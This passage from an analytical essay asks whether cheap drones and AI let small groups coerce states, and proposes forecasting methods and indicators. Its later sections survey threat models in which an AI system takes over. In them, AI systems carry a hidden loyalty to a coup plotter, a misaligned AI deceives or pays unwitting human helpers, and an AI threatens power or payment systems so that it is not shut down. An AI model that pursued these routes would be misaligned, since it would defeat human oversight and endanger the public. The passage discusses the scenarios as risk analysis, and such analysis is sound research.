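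Failed attempts matter because a success rate alone can mislead. In Sechser's data, challengers that spent less on their military than the target succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those that spent more. Weak states may make threats only when they expect to win, and Sechser argues that giving in to a powerful challenger harms a target's reputation more than giving in to a weak one. If cheap drones led weaker groups to make more threats, the share that succeeded could fall even while more small groups won concessions.

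### Why the smallest winner keeps getting smaller

Forecasters could track threshold scale by recording the smallest group that wins a concession of a given grade in each period. If the smallest group to win a grade 2 concession had 20,000 members in one decade and 800 in the next, the threshold would seem to have fallen sharply.

The trouble is that an all-time record can only go down. Imagine a world in which one in ten successful groups has fewer than 500 members, and this never changes. The chance that at least one of the first n winners is that small is:

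**1 − 0.9ⁿ**

After five concessions the chance is 41 percent, and after twenty it is 88 percent. The record has probably fallen, but only because the list is longer. In any unchanging process like this one, the nth case has a 1 in n chance of setting a record. Twenty concessions would therefore produce two or three new lows after the first case, and news reports might treat each one as a sign that coercion was getting easier.

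Measuring the minimum separately for each decade solves only part of the problem, because the smallest group to win a concession will usually be smaller in a decade with twenty concessions than in a decade with five. Better reporting also lowers the minimum, since it mostly adds small and obscure cases. Analysts could correct for this by repeatedly drawing five cases at random from the busier decade and averaging the size of the smallest group in each draw.

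The minimum also depends on one estimate of a group's size, and the smallest group on a list is often one whose size has been underestimated. Counting all the concessions won by groups below a fixed size is more reliable, but forecasters have to set the cutoff beforehand. Colombia's ELN and Mali's JNIM both have about 6,000 fighters, so an analyst who wanted more successes by "small" groups could raise the cutoff from 5,000 to 7,000 after one of them won a concession.

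### Three concessions in three years

Even a good count will be hard to interpret because the numbers are so small. Suppose that groups with fewer than 5,000 fighters have been winning 0.3 grade 2 concessions a year (an invented rate). Three years should then bring 0.9 on average, but suppose that three groups succeed in that time.

If concessions happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number m, the chance of seeing exactly k is:

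**P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!**

For m = 0.9, the chance of three or more concessions is about 6 percent if the rate has not changed. This does not make it almost certain that the rate has risen, because the 6 percent is not the probability that the rate is unchanged.

To estimate the chance that the rate has risen, a forecaster needs a specific alternative to the old rate and a prior probability for it. Suppose the alternative is that the rate has tripled, so that the expected number of concessions is 2.7. The chance of exactly three concessions would then be 22 percent, about 4.5 times the 4.9 percent chance at the old rate. A forecaster who initially gave a tripling a 25 percent chance (odds of 1 to 3) would now give it about 60 percent (odds of 4.5 to 3).

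| Concessions in three years | Chance at the old rate | Chance if the rate has tripled | Probability of a tripling, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 7% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 18% | 14% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 60% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% | 82% |

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. A sceptic who began at 1 to 9 would reach only 33 percent after three concessions. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposed counting how often past military technologies helped one side more than the other, which could make the starting odds less arbitrary.

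The old rate is uncertain too. If it was 0.5 a year, the chance of three or more concessions with no change in the rate rises from 6 to 19 percent. Concessions may also cluster. The Houthis won one from Saudi Arabia in 2024 and another from the United States in 2025, but the two were hardly independent, since both involved the same leaders, weapons and sponsor. Counting only each group's first success of a given grade would reduce this problem but leave even fewer cases.

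Searching through many series makes false alarms more likely. If ten unrelated counts each had a 6 percent chance of looking this unusual, there would be almost an even chance that at least one would. A real tripling of the rate could also take years to become clear. Over ten years, a tripled rate would typically produce nine concessions instead of three, and seeing nine would raise the probability of a tripling from 25 to 94 percent.

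### Signs that could appear earlier

Governments can't wait ten years for an answer, so forecasters also need indicators that change sooner. There are three kinds: what attackers can buy or build (inputs), what their attacks do (effects), and what governments give up (concessions). Inputs change first but are the weakest evidence of coercion.

Three public sources cover much of the middle layer. ACLED records political violence from news and local reports, including attacks that kill nobody. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden records individual events only if they kill at least one person, so it would omit many of Ukraine's refinery strikes. PortWatch, a free service of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), counts ships in straits and canals using the signals the ships broadcast.

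| Layer | Indicator | Source | Coverage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Price of a guided drone | Makers' prices, army contracts | Mostly Ukraine, Russia and China | Armed groups may pay smugglers more |
| Inputs | Range; drones per operator | Examinations of captured drones | Wherever armies publish what they find | Misses groups that attract little attention |
| Effects | Attacks | ACLED | Nearly worldwide, with different starting years | Depends on local reporting |
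| Effects | Deadly attacks | UCDP | Worldwide since 1989 | Omits attacks on property that kill nobody |
| Effects | Hits per launch | Defenders' daily tallies | A few wars, above all Ukraine | Defenders choose what to publish |
| Effects | Defender's cost | Budgets and contracts | States with open budgets | Includes equipment that serves other purposes |
| Effects | War-risk premiums | Quotes in the shipping press | Dangerous waters | Quotes can differ from what owners pay |
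| Effects | Ship traffic | PortWatch | Daily since 2019 | Misses ships that switch off their transmitters |
| Concessions | Successes by size of group | A dataset coded by hand | Someone would have to build it | Misses secret deals |

Some input measures can seem more alarming than they should. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, cites an estimate by Anthony Aguirre that AI could bring the cost of killing a person in war below $400, and judges that Ukraine's drones have nearly reached that level. That cost matters to soldiers, but the roadside bombs in Iraq were cheap too, and for years they did little to change American policy.

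Forecasters need to define effects carefully. On 22 July 2026 the Houthis said they had fired at two tankers, the Encelia and the Layla. Only Houthi sources said the Layla had been hit, according to *Why did the Houthis break their maritime silence to target Saudi oil?* (Ali, 2026). A database that accepted Houthi claims would record two hits, and a stricter database would record one. Mexico's counts of drone bombs and drone attacks differ for a similar reason. Either definition can reveal a trend if it stays the same throughout.

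Indicators of effects can also diverge. ACLED's *Regional power struggles fuel simmering tensions across the Red Sea* (2025) recorded 84 percent fewer Houthi attacks in the Red Sea from January to late November 2025 than in the previous year. Container traffic through Suez still stayed near its low because shipping companies feared the attacks would resume. A forecaster who tracked only the number of attacks would have concluded that the Houthis had lost most of their influence over trade.

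Russia's bombardment of Ukraine did much more harm in 2025 than in 2023, but Kyiv still refused Moscow's terms. CSIS measures the bombardment in damage-days, the number of days in a month on which a region reports any damage. A day with one damaged building counts the same as a day with fifty, and the measure stops rising once a region is hit every day. Even so, it rose from 2 a month in 2023 to 12 in 2025 for the typical frontline region, though only from 2 to 3 in the rear.

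The strongest early sign of a falling threshold would probably be a group of under 5,000 people, without a sponsor, keeping traffic down or premiums up for six months after the state began to respond. The cartels have not done this with drones, and Conti did not do it with ransomware. A single spectacular attack, even one on the scale of Operation Spiderweb, would be much weaker evidence.

### What forecasting platforms already ask

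Forecasting sites have plenty of questions about attacks and autonomous weapons, but apparently none about whether a small group will force a concession from a government. Accrue compiled a list of Houthi-related markets, and nearly all of them are about attacks or retaliation. One was about whether Saudi Arabia and the Houthis would reach a peace deal by the end of 2023, and it resolved no.

The closest current forecast concerns two states. On 14 November 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave an 18.5 percent chance that the United States and Iran would agree a deal on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz by the end of the year (Mann 2026, *US-Iran Hormuz Deal Odds Fall to 18.5%*). The figure had fallen 17 points in a week.

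On Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' forecasts, Wombat's question *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?* stood at 68 percent in late 2024 and 80 percent, from 59 forecasters, by October 2025. A massacre with no demand attached would resolve it yes, so the question measures harm rather than coercion. An earlier Metaculus question asked whether anyone would carry out an assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025. The forecast was 38 percent when forecasting closed, and the question resolved no, though that single result does not show that the forecasters were wrong.

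Forecasters on another Metaculus question (2025) predicted when a G20 member would first field lethal AI weapons that need no human approval to attack. Their median answer in August 2025 was May 2031, but only 17 people had answered. This was before the reports that a Russian drone had chosen its own target in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Russia is a G20 member, so the answer may now depend more on what evidence counts than on what the technology can do.

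The most useful existing question about inputs may be *Will a fully autonomous military drone cost less than $1000 by 2028?* on Manifold, a play-money site where traders put the probability at 66 percent. To count, the drone must carry at least 1 kilogram for 20 kilometres, find its own targets without a radio link, and hit more than 10 percent of the time. Ukraine's $450 guided drone meets the price condition, but a person still has to mark its target.

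For shipping, Good Judgment Open's *When will the 7-day moving average of daily transit calls* (2025) asked when Suez traffic would recover to 60 ships a day, using PortWatch data. The weekly average keeps one quiet day from deciding the result. The same site asked whether tanker traffic at Hormuz would drop below 15 a day for two consecutive days in 2026. PortWatch's record low was 26 when the question opened. In March, Good Judgment Open forecasters put the chance of such a drop at 56 percent.

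Small differences in a forecasting question's rules can reverse its answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Houthis (Ansarallah movement) attack a commercial shipping vessel* (2025) counted attacks that a warship intercepted. A Polymarket question reproduced by Struct counted only direct hits and seizures. If the navy shot down every drone fired at a tanker, the RAND question would resolve yes and the Polymarket question would resolve no.

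### Four questions with exact rules

The following questions would cover the three layers. All of them would open on 1 January 2027.

1. *Will Saudi Arabia end its restrictions on Hodeidah port or Sanaa airport by 30 June 2027?* This resolves yes if the Saudi government or its coalition announces that it has stopped restricting commercial ships at Hodeidah or commercial flights at Sanaa, and the restrictions stay lifted for 90 days, even if that runs past 30 June. A deal in which the Houthis give something in return counts. A humanitarian exemption, a prisoner exchange or a ceasefire that leaves the restrictions in place does not.

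2. *How many armed or hacking groups with fewer than 5,000 members will win a grade 2 concession from a national government in 2027 and 2028?* The coding rules above apply, and disputed cases do not count. Size means the midpoint of the latest estimates that UN experts or governments other than the target published before the demand. For a group with no such estimate, the coders use court records or independent research. The government must not reverse the concession for 180 days. Three coders who do not know each other's answers decide by majority.

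3. *Will attacks by a non-state group halve traffic through a major strait or canal in 2027?* This resolves yes if PortWatch's seven-day average of transit calls falls at least 50 percent below the average for the 90 days before an attack, within 30 days of that attack. At least two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse must attribute the attack to the group. Intercepted attacks count, but the question excludes any fall that follows an accident or a state's blockade of the same waterway. The data are those PortWatch shows on 31 January 2028.

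4. *Will investigators confirm an armed group's repeated use of terminal guidance by the end of 2027?* This resolves yes if a UN body, a government or an independent weapons-research organisation publishes an examination of drones from at least five separate attacks by one non-state group, and finds software that can steer toward a moving target without the pilot. Satellite positioning, stabilisation and fibre-optic control do not count.

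The Saudi question would test the coding rules on an ongoing case, though the Houthis are far too large for the result to be much evidence about small groups. Hürriyet Daily News reports that their offer also includes the release of all detainees. The rules therefore exclude prisoner exchanges, which would be poor evidence of coercion because both sides may want them. Riyadh has shown little sign of yielding. A coalition official said at the end of November that Saudi Arabia would keep up military pressure until the Houthis negotiated, according to Gulf Times' *Yemen war can end 'tomorrow' if Houthis come to the table* (2026). *Houthis Threaten Saudi Red Sea Ports As Coalition Mounts 'Military Response'* (Abouhassira and Tolba, 2026) reports that the Houthis told ships to leave Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports the same day.

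The waiting periods in the first two questions follow RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Houthi movement and Yemen reach a ceasefire* (2023), which required a ceasefire to last at least six months. A waiting period delays the answer, but it prevents a promise that collapses within days, like the energy ceasefire of October 2026, from counting as a success.

The second question is about the number of concessions because a yes-or-no version would lose information. At the invented rate of 0.3 concessions a year, the chance of at least one in two years is 45 percent. If the rate tripled, the chance would be 83 percent, so a yes would be less than twice as likely as at the old rate. Two years without a concession would be stronger evidence, because that outcome is over three times as likely at the old rate as at the higher one.

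For attacks on ships, question writers might prefer an official source such as the UN's monthly reports on the Houthis, which the Security Council first required in January 2024. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that the latest extension of this requirement ran only to 15 July. A question that relies on these reports needs a backup source in case the Council lets them lapse.

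### Separating AI from everything else

If small groups started winning more often, forecasters would still have to work out whether AI was the reason. The clearest evidence would come from an army that was short of AI guidance modules and used a lottery to decide which drone teams got them. The teams would have the same drones and face the same jammers, so any large difference in their hit rates would probably be due to the software.

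Without a lottery, analysts can compare how the two sets of teams change over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the teams with modules raise their hit rate from 20 to 50 percent, while the teams without them drop from 20 to 15 percent because the enemy's jamming has improved. The software's effect is then about 35 points rather than 30, since the guided teams would otherwise have got worse too. The estimate will be too high if commanders gave the modules to their best pilots.

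Adding teams that fly drones by fibre-optic cable would help further. Comparing them with the radio teams would show how much it helps to defeat jamming by any means. Comparing the AI-guided teams with the cable teams would show what the software adds beyond that, for example by making up for unskilled pilots.

Comparing different armed groups is much less reliable. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, studied five groups in the Middle East and found that they varied considerably in technical skill and ability to innovate, although all of them could easily get commercial drones. A group that adopts guidance software early is probably better organised to begin with. Following one group fighting one state before and after it gets the software would be more informative. Even then, a sponsor that sends guidance modules may send money and intelligence at the same time, so coders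 should record when each kind of help began.

Hit rates would show whether AI saves labour and drones, and forecasters could then use the formula for the number of people needed to estimate how much smaller a group could be. They would have to measure separately whether governments concede more often, and that would take much longer to show up in the data.

Analysts could compare cyber-extortion before and after sudden changes in access to AI, such as the release of a capable open-weight model. If AI matters, extortion that relies on breaking into networks should rise more than extortion that relies on bribing an employee for a password, because AI agents help less with bribery. Police and insurers would have to record how the criminals got in. They would also need evidence of what the AI did, which Britain's government has not given for the November attack on its pensions department. If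 officials apply the label "AI-enabled" more loosely each year, such attacks will seem to increase even if hackers' methods stay the same.

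## What a lower threshold would mean for AI catastrophe scenarios

The same evidence often appears in warnings about AI catastrophe and in arguments about coercion, especially cheap drones in Ukraine and AI agents that can hack. But a catastrophe may not involve coercion. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible doesn't need to make demands, and officers who stage a coup take power without bargaining for it. A lower threshold for coercing states would therefore matter more for some catastrophes than for others.

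Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes that are often confused: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They argue that each step towards any of these outcomes needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a terrible disaster does not show that it could cause extinction, because people live in many places and some would adapt. Recent drone and hacking campaigns are evidence about the early steps at most.

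### Mass killing or blackmail by a small group

Armies still rely on human pilots largely because a battlefield drone has to tell enemies from friends, cope with decoys and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, points out that an attacker willing to kill anyone doesn't face these problems. Drones that massacre civilians would need less autonomy than drones that win battles, so they could arrive sooner. Choussat thinks ethics and the lack of a military use hold such weapons back more than engineering does.

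Critics object that trucks and rifles already kill more people for less money and effort. Almost anyone can get a truck, yet attackers have rarely done as much damage with one as they could. The record of drone attacks so far supports this objection. Mexican cartels killed 77 people in 221 known drone attacks over five years, while two truck bombs killed 299 people in Beirut in one morning in 1983. If motive and competence limit mass killing, another method might not add many deaths. The main reason to doubt the objection is that a drone's operator can stay far away and may survive to attack again.

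Choussat's case depends more on the size of the threat than on the number of deaths. A large enough drone force could put a whole city at risk, which no stock of trucks or rifles can do. He considers such a force a more controllable deterrent than chemical weapons, which are hard to spread widely, or biological ones, which could also harm the side that released them. He expects rogue states to gain more than superpowers, which already have nuclear weapons. Terrorist groups might get such drones from smugglers or a sponsor, since most of the parts are ordinary electronics.

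Threatening a city would take a large organisation. Operation Spiderweb used only 117 small drones, and it still took a state intelligence service about eighteen months. A force that endangered a city would have to be many times larger, and its builders would have to test and hide it while the police looked for them. A weak state could build such a force on its own territory, but a few dozen people probably couldn't unless someone gave them finished weapons.

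Blackmailers would also face the usual problems of coercion. A government that gave in once would have little reason to believe the threat was over, and it could use any delay to search for the drones. The same weapons would work better for deterrence, so if Choussat is right about the technology, it may do more to protect weak states from attack than to help small groups extract concessions.

In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) worries more about small, selective attacks. He used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now helps run a firm that sells safety services to AI companies, a commercial interest he declares. He argues that many terrorists choose their level of violence carefully, because they want a political result. AI would help them mainly by making unskilled attackers competent, and freely available models would be good enough for groups that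 don't mind hitting some of the wrong people. He expects such attacks within a few years.

Selective attacks are closer to coercion than massacres are. Abrahms found that groups that mostly attacked soldiers and officials were more successful than those that mostly attacked civilians. But easier assassination wouldn't necessarily bring more concessions. After the murder of Uruapan's mayor, for example, Mexico's government sent in more forces.

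### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some attackers do not want concessions, so the difficulty of coercing a state does not protect against them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every small group from committing a serious crime, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate.

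Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would have both the wish and the means. He then makes the bomb harder to build, so that five semi-skilled people need a year to produce one small device. Most cities might well survive in that world. But if the same five people could release a disease that killed billions, one success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. The danger therefore depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much harm each use does.

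Drones in the hands of small groups fall well short of causing what Bostrom calls devastation, which he defines as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or a drop of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. If each drone attack killed 10,000 people, more than three times as many as the attacks of 11 September 2001, it would take about 120,000 attacks to kill that many. An engineered disease could spread by itself, which is why Bostrom's clearest warnings about small groups concern biology.

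He does name swarms of killer drones as a possible danger to civilisation, but in a different part of the argument, about weapons that give states a strong reason to strike first. Evidence from cartels and insurgents is of little use in judging that danger, which depends on whether one state's drones could disarm another before it could retaliate.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests comparing it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such easy and devastating technologies are extremely unlikely. He adds that the answer depends on the state of the world as well as on physics. A germ that causes a pandemic in one population may do little in an immune one. Similarly, a Shahed drone is far more dangerous to a country without interceptors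 than to Ukraine.

### Seizing a state from within

The people best placed to take over a state usually work for it already. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions. Davidson says in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that so few can be enough because soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most side with whoever they think will win. If the plotters seize a radio station and some key buildings, and nobody objects, the rest of the army may conclude that the coup has already succeeded.

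The main obstacle to a coup has always been getting people to cooperate, not the number of troops. Plotters have to find people who will follow illegal orders, and soldiers in established democracies rarely do. A new ruler then needs civil servants and workers to cooperate too. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

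Forethought describes three ways in which very capable AI could remove this obstacle:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey him. In one of the report's scenarios, an army rushes robots into service during a crisis without settling whether they should put the law or the president first.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to later ones. The army eventually buys equipment that runs on them.
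- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the strongest AI for themselves. They use it to plan a takeover, hack the army's automated weapons or build weapons of their own in secret.

Replacing people with AI could make a plot much less likely to be exposed, even if it added no force. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 5 percent chance of refusing and warning the authorities (an invented figure). A plot that needs ten people then has about a 60 percent chance of going undetected, while one that needs a hundred has about a 1 in 170 chance. If AI did the work of ninety of those hundred people, the larger plot's chance of going undetected would also rise to about 60 percent.

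Cheap drones give rebels more force, but the rebels still have to beat the state's army. Automated soldiers would instead let someone inside the state control that army without its consent, and the price of the machines would hardly matter. Davidson thinks it might be enough for 10 percent of a military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter, if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis.

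Assad's fall is some evidence that soldiers' consent matters, since many of his poorly paid conscripts abandoned their posts. Robots would not have deserted over low pay, so the same technology could have kept a dictator in power against rebels who had cheap drones.

No army is close to automating its soldiers, and even in Ukraine people still do most of the launching, flying and repairing of drones. Hacking is the most advanced of the abilities Forethought lists, since AI agents have already broken into hardened test networks. An attempt to seize power with AI might therefore begin with exclusive access to hacking tools, long before armies have robot soldiers.

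### Did mass armies give citizens their power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* treats soldiers' refusal as a check on rulers. The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* considers the broader idea that citizens gained political power because rulers needed them to fight. When armoured horsemen dominated war, a small elite could rule. Once guns made large numbers of ordinary men decisive in war, governments had to offer them something in return for fighting. If robots replace human soldiers, a government's strength may no longer depend on its popularity.

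The history is more complicated than this. One reader of the essay objected that longbows, pikes and guns were clearly beating cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most countries became democratic. Another argued that rulers had to bargain with a trained and fairly prosperous class, such as the heavy infantry of ancient Athens, rather than with the masses. A third pointed to the skilled rowers of the Athenian fleet, many of them poor. The essay also gives other explanations for the success of democracies, including their ability to raise more tax and to change governments without a civil war.

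If wars require many skilled drone pilots, a government has to keep those pilots loyal. Terminal guidance shortens their training, which makes each pilot easier to replace and gives pilots less leverage. But the government would still need many pilots, as well as people to build and supply the drones.

Critics of the essay also doubt that robots could make a hostile population productive. An occupier can easily bomb a country, but it needs people to cooperate to run the mines and factories there. Myanmar's generals have jets, drones and conscripts, but after more than five years they still don't control much of the country. The essay's defenders reply that robots could run the mines and factories too, so a ruler would no longer need the population's cooperation. The two sides disagree largely about how much of the economy will still depend on human work, and how many people a ruler would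 be willing to kill or expel. Strikes and civil disobedience would still constrain a ruler who had automated only the military, but they might not if the whole economy were automated.

### How much force would a misaligned AI need?

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The force it would need to take over depends on what "taking over" means. At one extreme, it might need none. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) argues that people will willingly put powerful AI systems in charge of infrastructure, so the systems won't have to seize it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through a series of small decisions that each save time or money. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI outcompetes people for land, energy and materials until the economy stops producing some of what people need. The relevant evidence for these scenarios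 would be how much authority companies and governments hand to AI and whether they can take it back, not drone warfare.

Killing everyone is the other extreme. A 2025 report from RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate warming of the climate. According to The Sociable, it concluded that an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction
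2. access to key physical systems
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers

The researcher Michael Vermeer argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that it would be much harder for AI to kill off humans than many people assume.

The drone wars are most relevant to an AI's need to survive without people. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI that killed the people who run power grids and make chips would destroy what keeps it running. It could not be sure of replacing them unless it had already tested every step of the supply chain. Robots with good hands would help, but they would also need skills that many workers learn only on the job.

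Several campaigns show that supply and repair can be hard even for organisations with plenty of people. A lack of Western parts slowed Russia's refinery repairs, and Chinese export limits helped end the Myanmar resistance's lead in drones. In both Myanmar and Syria, infantry had to occupy the ground that drones helped win. An AI that seized power stations and chip factories by force would also have to guard, supply and repair them. It could salvage existing equipment for a while, but would have to start making new parts before the old ones wore out.

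These examples are weaker evidence about a world in which robots already do most physical work. RAND researchers warn that advances in robotics and AI are converging and could give AI systems bodies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than humans could still come to outnumber us and control more resources. Their numbers would matter much more once they could make and maintain their own machines.

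### Could threats or human helpers take the place of force?

An AI without robots might instead threaten governments by breaking into power or payment systems and demanding that nobody shut it down. This would be deterrence, which may be easier than compellence. It would be harder for the AI to assure a government that it would not demand more later. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies a point from the study of war: a side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the weaker side may prefer to fight early. A government that left a hostile AI running would expect to face a more powerful one later, which is a strong reason not to give in.

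Paying or deceiving people seems more promising. Conti and the drug cartels hired technical staff, and an AI with money could do the same without telling its employees who they worked for, though it would then be exposed to leaks, as Conti was. A human leader who wanted the AI's help to seize power would be a more useful ally than any number of hired technicians. *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that a coup with a deceptively misaligned AI might succeed at first, until the AI took power itself.

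Mohseni also looks at the bargain from the other side and asks what leverage people would have over an AI that didn't care about them. In his model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, of which people receive a share x. If they reach a deal, the AI keeps 1 − x. Without a deal, it can still produce a fraction θ of its full output, minus a fraction γ that people are able to destroy. The AI therefore accepts a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ. Let x_h be the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. A deal that leaves them better off than that is possible only if:

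**x_h < 1 − θ + γ**

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. If the AI could produce 80 percent of its output without people, a deal that leaves them at least that well off is possible even if they can't damage the AI's output, because the tenth they need is less than the 20 percent of output the AI would lose without them. If it could produce 95 percent without them, people would also need to be able to destroy more than 5 percent of its potential output. If it were fully independent, they would need to be able to destroy more than 10 percent. Even if such a deal is possible, people may not get a good one, because the AI may bargain better.

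Cheap weapons could in principle help people if a government lost control of an AI. Data centres, like refineries, are large, fixed and slow to repair, so the government could threaten them at fairly low cost. But Mohseni assumes that this leverage shrinks as AI improves, because the same damage destroys a smaller share of what the AI can produce. He concludes that people would eventually have to rely on the AI being aligned with them. He also notes two reasons for doubt: new tasks for people might keep appearing, and an AI that no longer needed people might have less reason to harm them.

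### Diffusion against concentration

Small groups become more dangerous as powerful weapons and AI spread, but a coup is easier when only a few people have that technology. Limiting access to reduce the danger from small groups can therefore increase the risk of a coup.

The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues for restricting access to dangerous AI. The cost of training AI of a given ability falls quickly, so many more people will later be able to build whatever the leading companies can build today. If some of that AI can make cheap weapons with no good defence, defenders will have to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one gap. The author concludes that a central authority, probably the American and Chinese governments, would have to control the most dangerous AI before it spread. He thinks this might be tolerable even if a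 handful of people ended up in charge, because AI could make everyone comfortable at so little cost that a few generous leaders would be enough to provide for the rest.

A reply to the essay rejects this because many people also enjoy having power over others. On this view, rulers began to treat ordinary people better when a peasant with a gun could kill a knight. Their ability to threaten rulers, which the reply calls "threat-value", protected them. Their economic usefulness didn't, since slaves were useful too. By this reasoning, cheap offensive weapons are good as long as they let small groups harm the powerful without being able to destroy them.

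Recent wars only partly support this reply. Cheap drones helped Myanmar's resistance against a military government only until the army caught up, and in Michoacán cartels used them against villagers. Cheap weapons help whoever is organised enough to use them, which may not be the citizens who need protection.

Bostrom's remedies involve the same trade-off. Preventing every catastrophic attack by a small group could require constant monitoring of everyone, with AI flagging suspicious behaviour for human officers. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. He admits that it would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could use the system against its opponents. But he argues that a carefully designed system, in which several independent bodies have to approve each use, might be safer than one that a frightened government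 builds in a hurry after an attack. Nielsen wants a solution that keeps the benefits of liberal institutions, for example by making it more profitable to develop protective technologies than dangerous ones.

Forethought recommends giving several vetted groups access to dangerous capabilities, so that no single person or office controls them. The right number of groups depends on the capability. AI that helps with political strategy should be widely available, while several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons. Hacking tools should go first to the people who protect important systems, much as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Forethought opposes merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary, though it acknowledges that a single project could reduce racing between companies and make models harder to steal.

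The table gives a rough judgement of how each approach would affect the three dangers.

| Approach | Attack by a small group | Seizure of a state | Takeover by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government project controls the strongest AI | Less likely, if nobody steals the models | More likely | Less pressure to rush, but no rival system to check the project's own |
| Several vetted organisations have access | Somewhat more likely than with one project | Less likely | Organisations can test one another's systems |
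| Anyone can download the strongest AI | Most likely | Less likely through exclusive access | Harder to shut down every copy |
| Governments monitor everyone | Less likely | More likely | Human helpers are easier to catch, but AI runs much of the monitoring |
| Governments protect fuel, power and computer systems | Less harmful | Little change | Less for an AI to threaten |

Protecting likely targets creates the least conflict between these aims. A country with fuel reserves, good backups and up-to-date software is harder for a small group to hurt, and none of these gives its leaders much more power over citizens. Fishman also favours this kind of protection, and laws against misusing AI for violence, over limits on how companies train it. Such measures would do little against an engineered disease, which is where the case for restricting access is strongest.

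How much a restriction improves safety also depends on how long it lasts. Sanctions did not stop Russia from getting chips for its drones. Open-weight models have been only months behind the leading models at hacking, so withholding a model gives defenders little time to fix their systems. To make a restriction last for years, governments would have to stop others from building similar models, and a small number of officials and executives would have exclusive access during that time.
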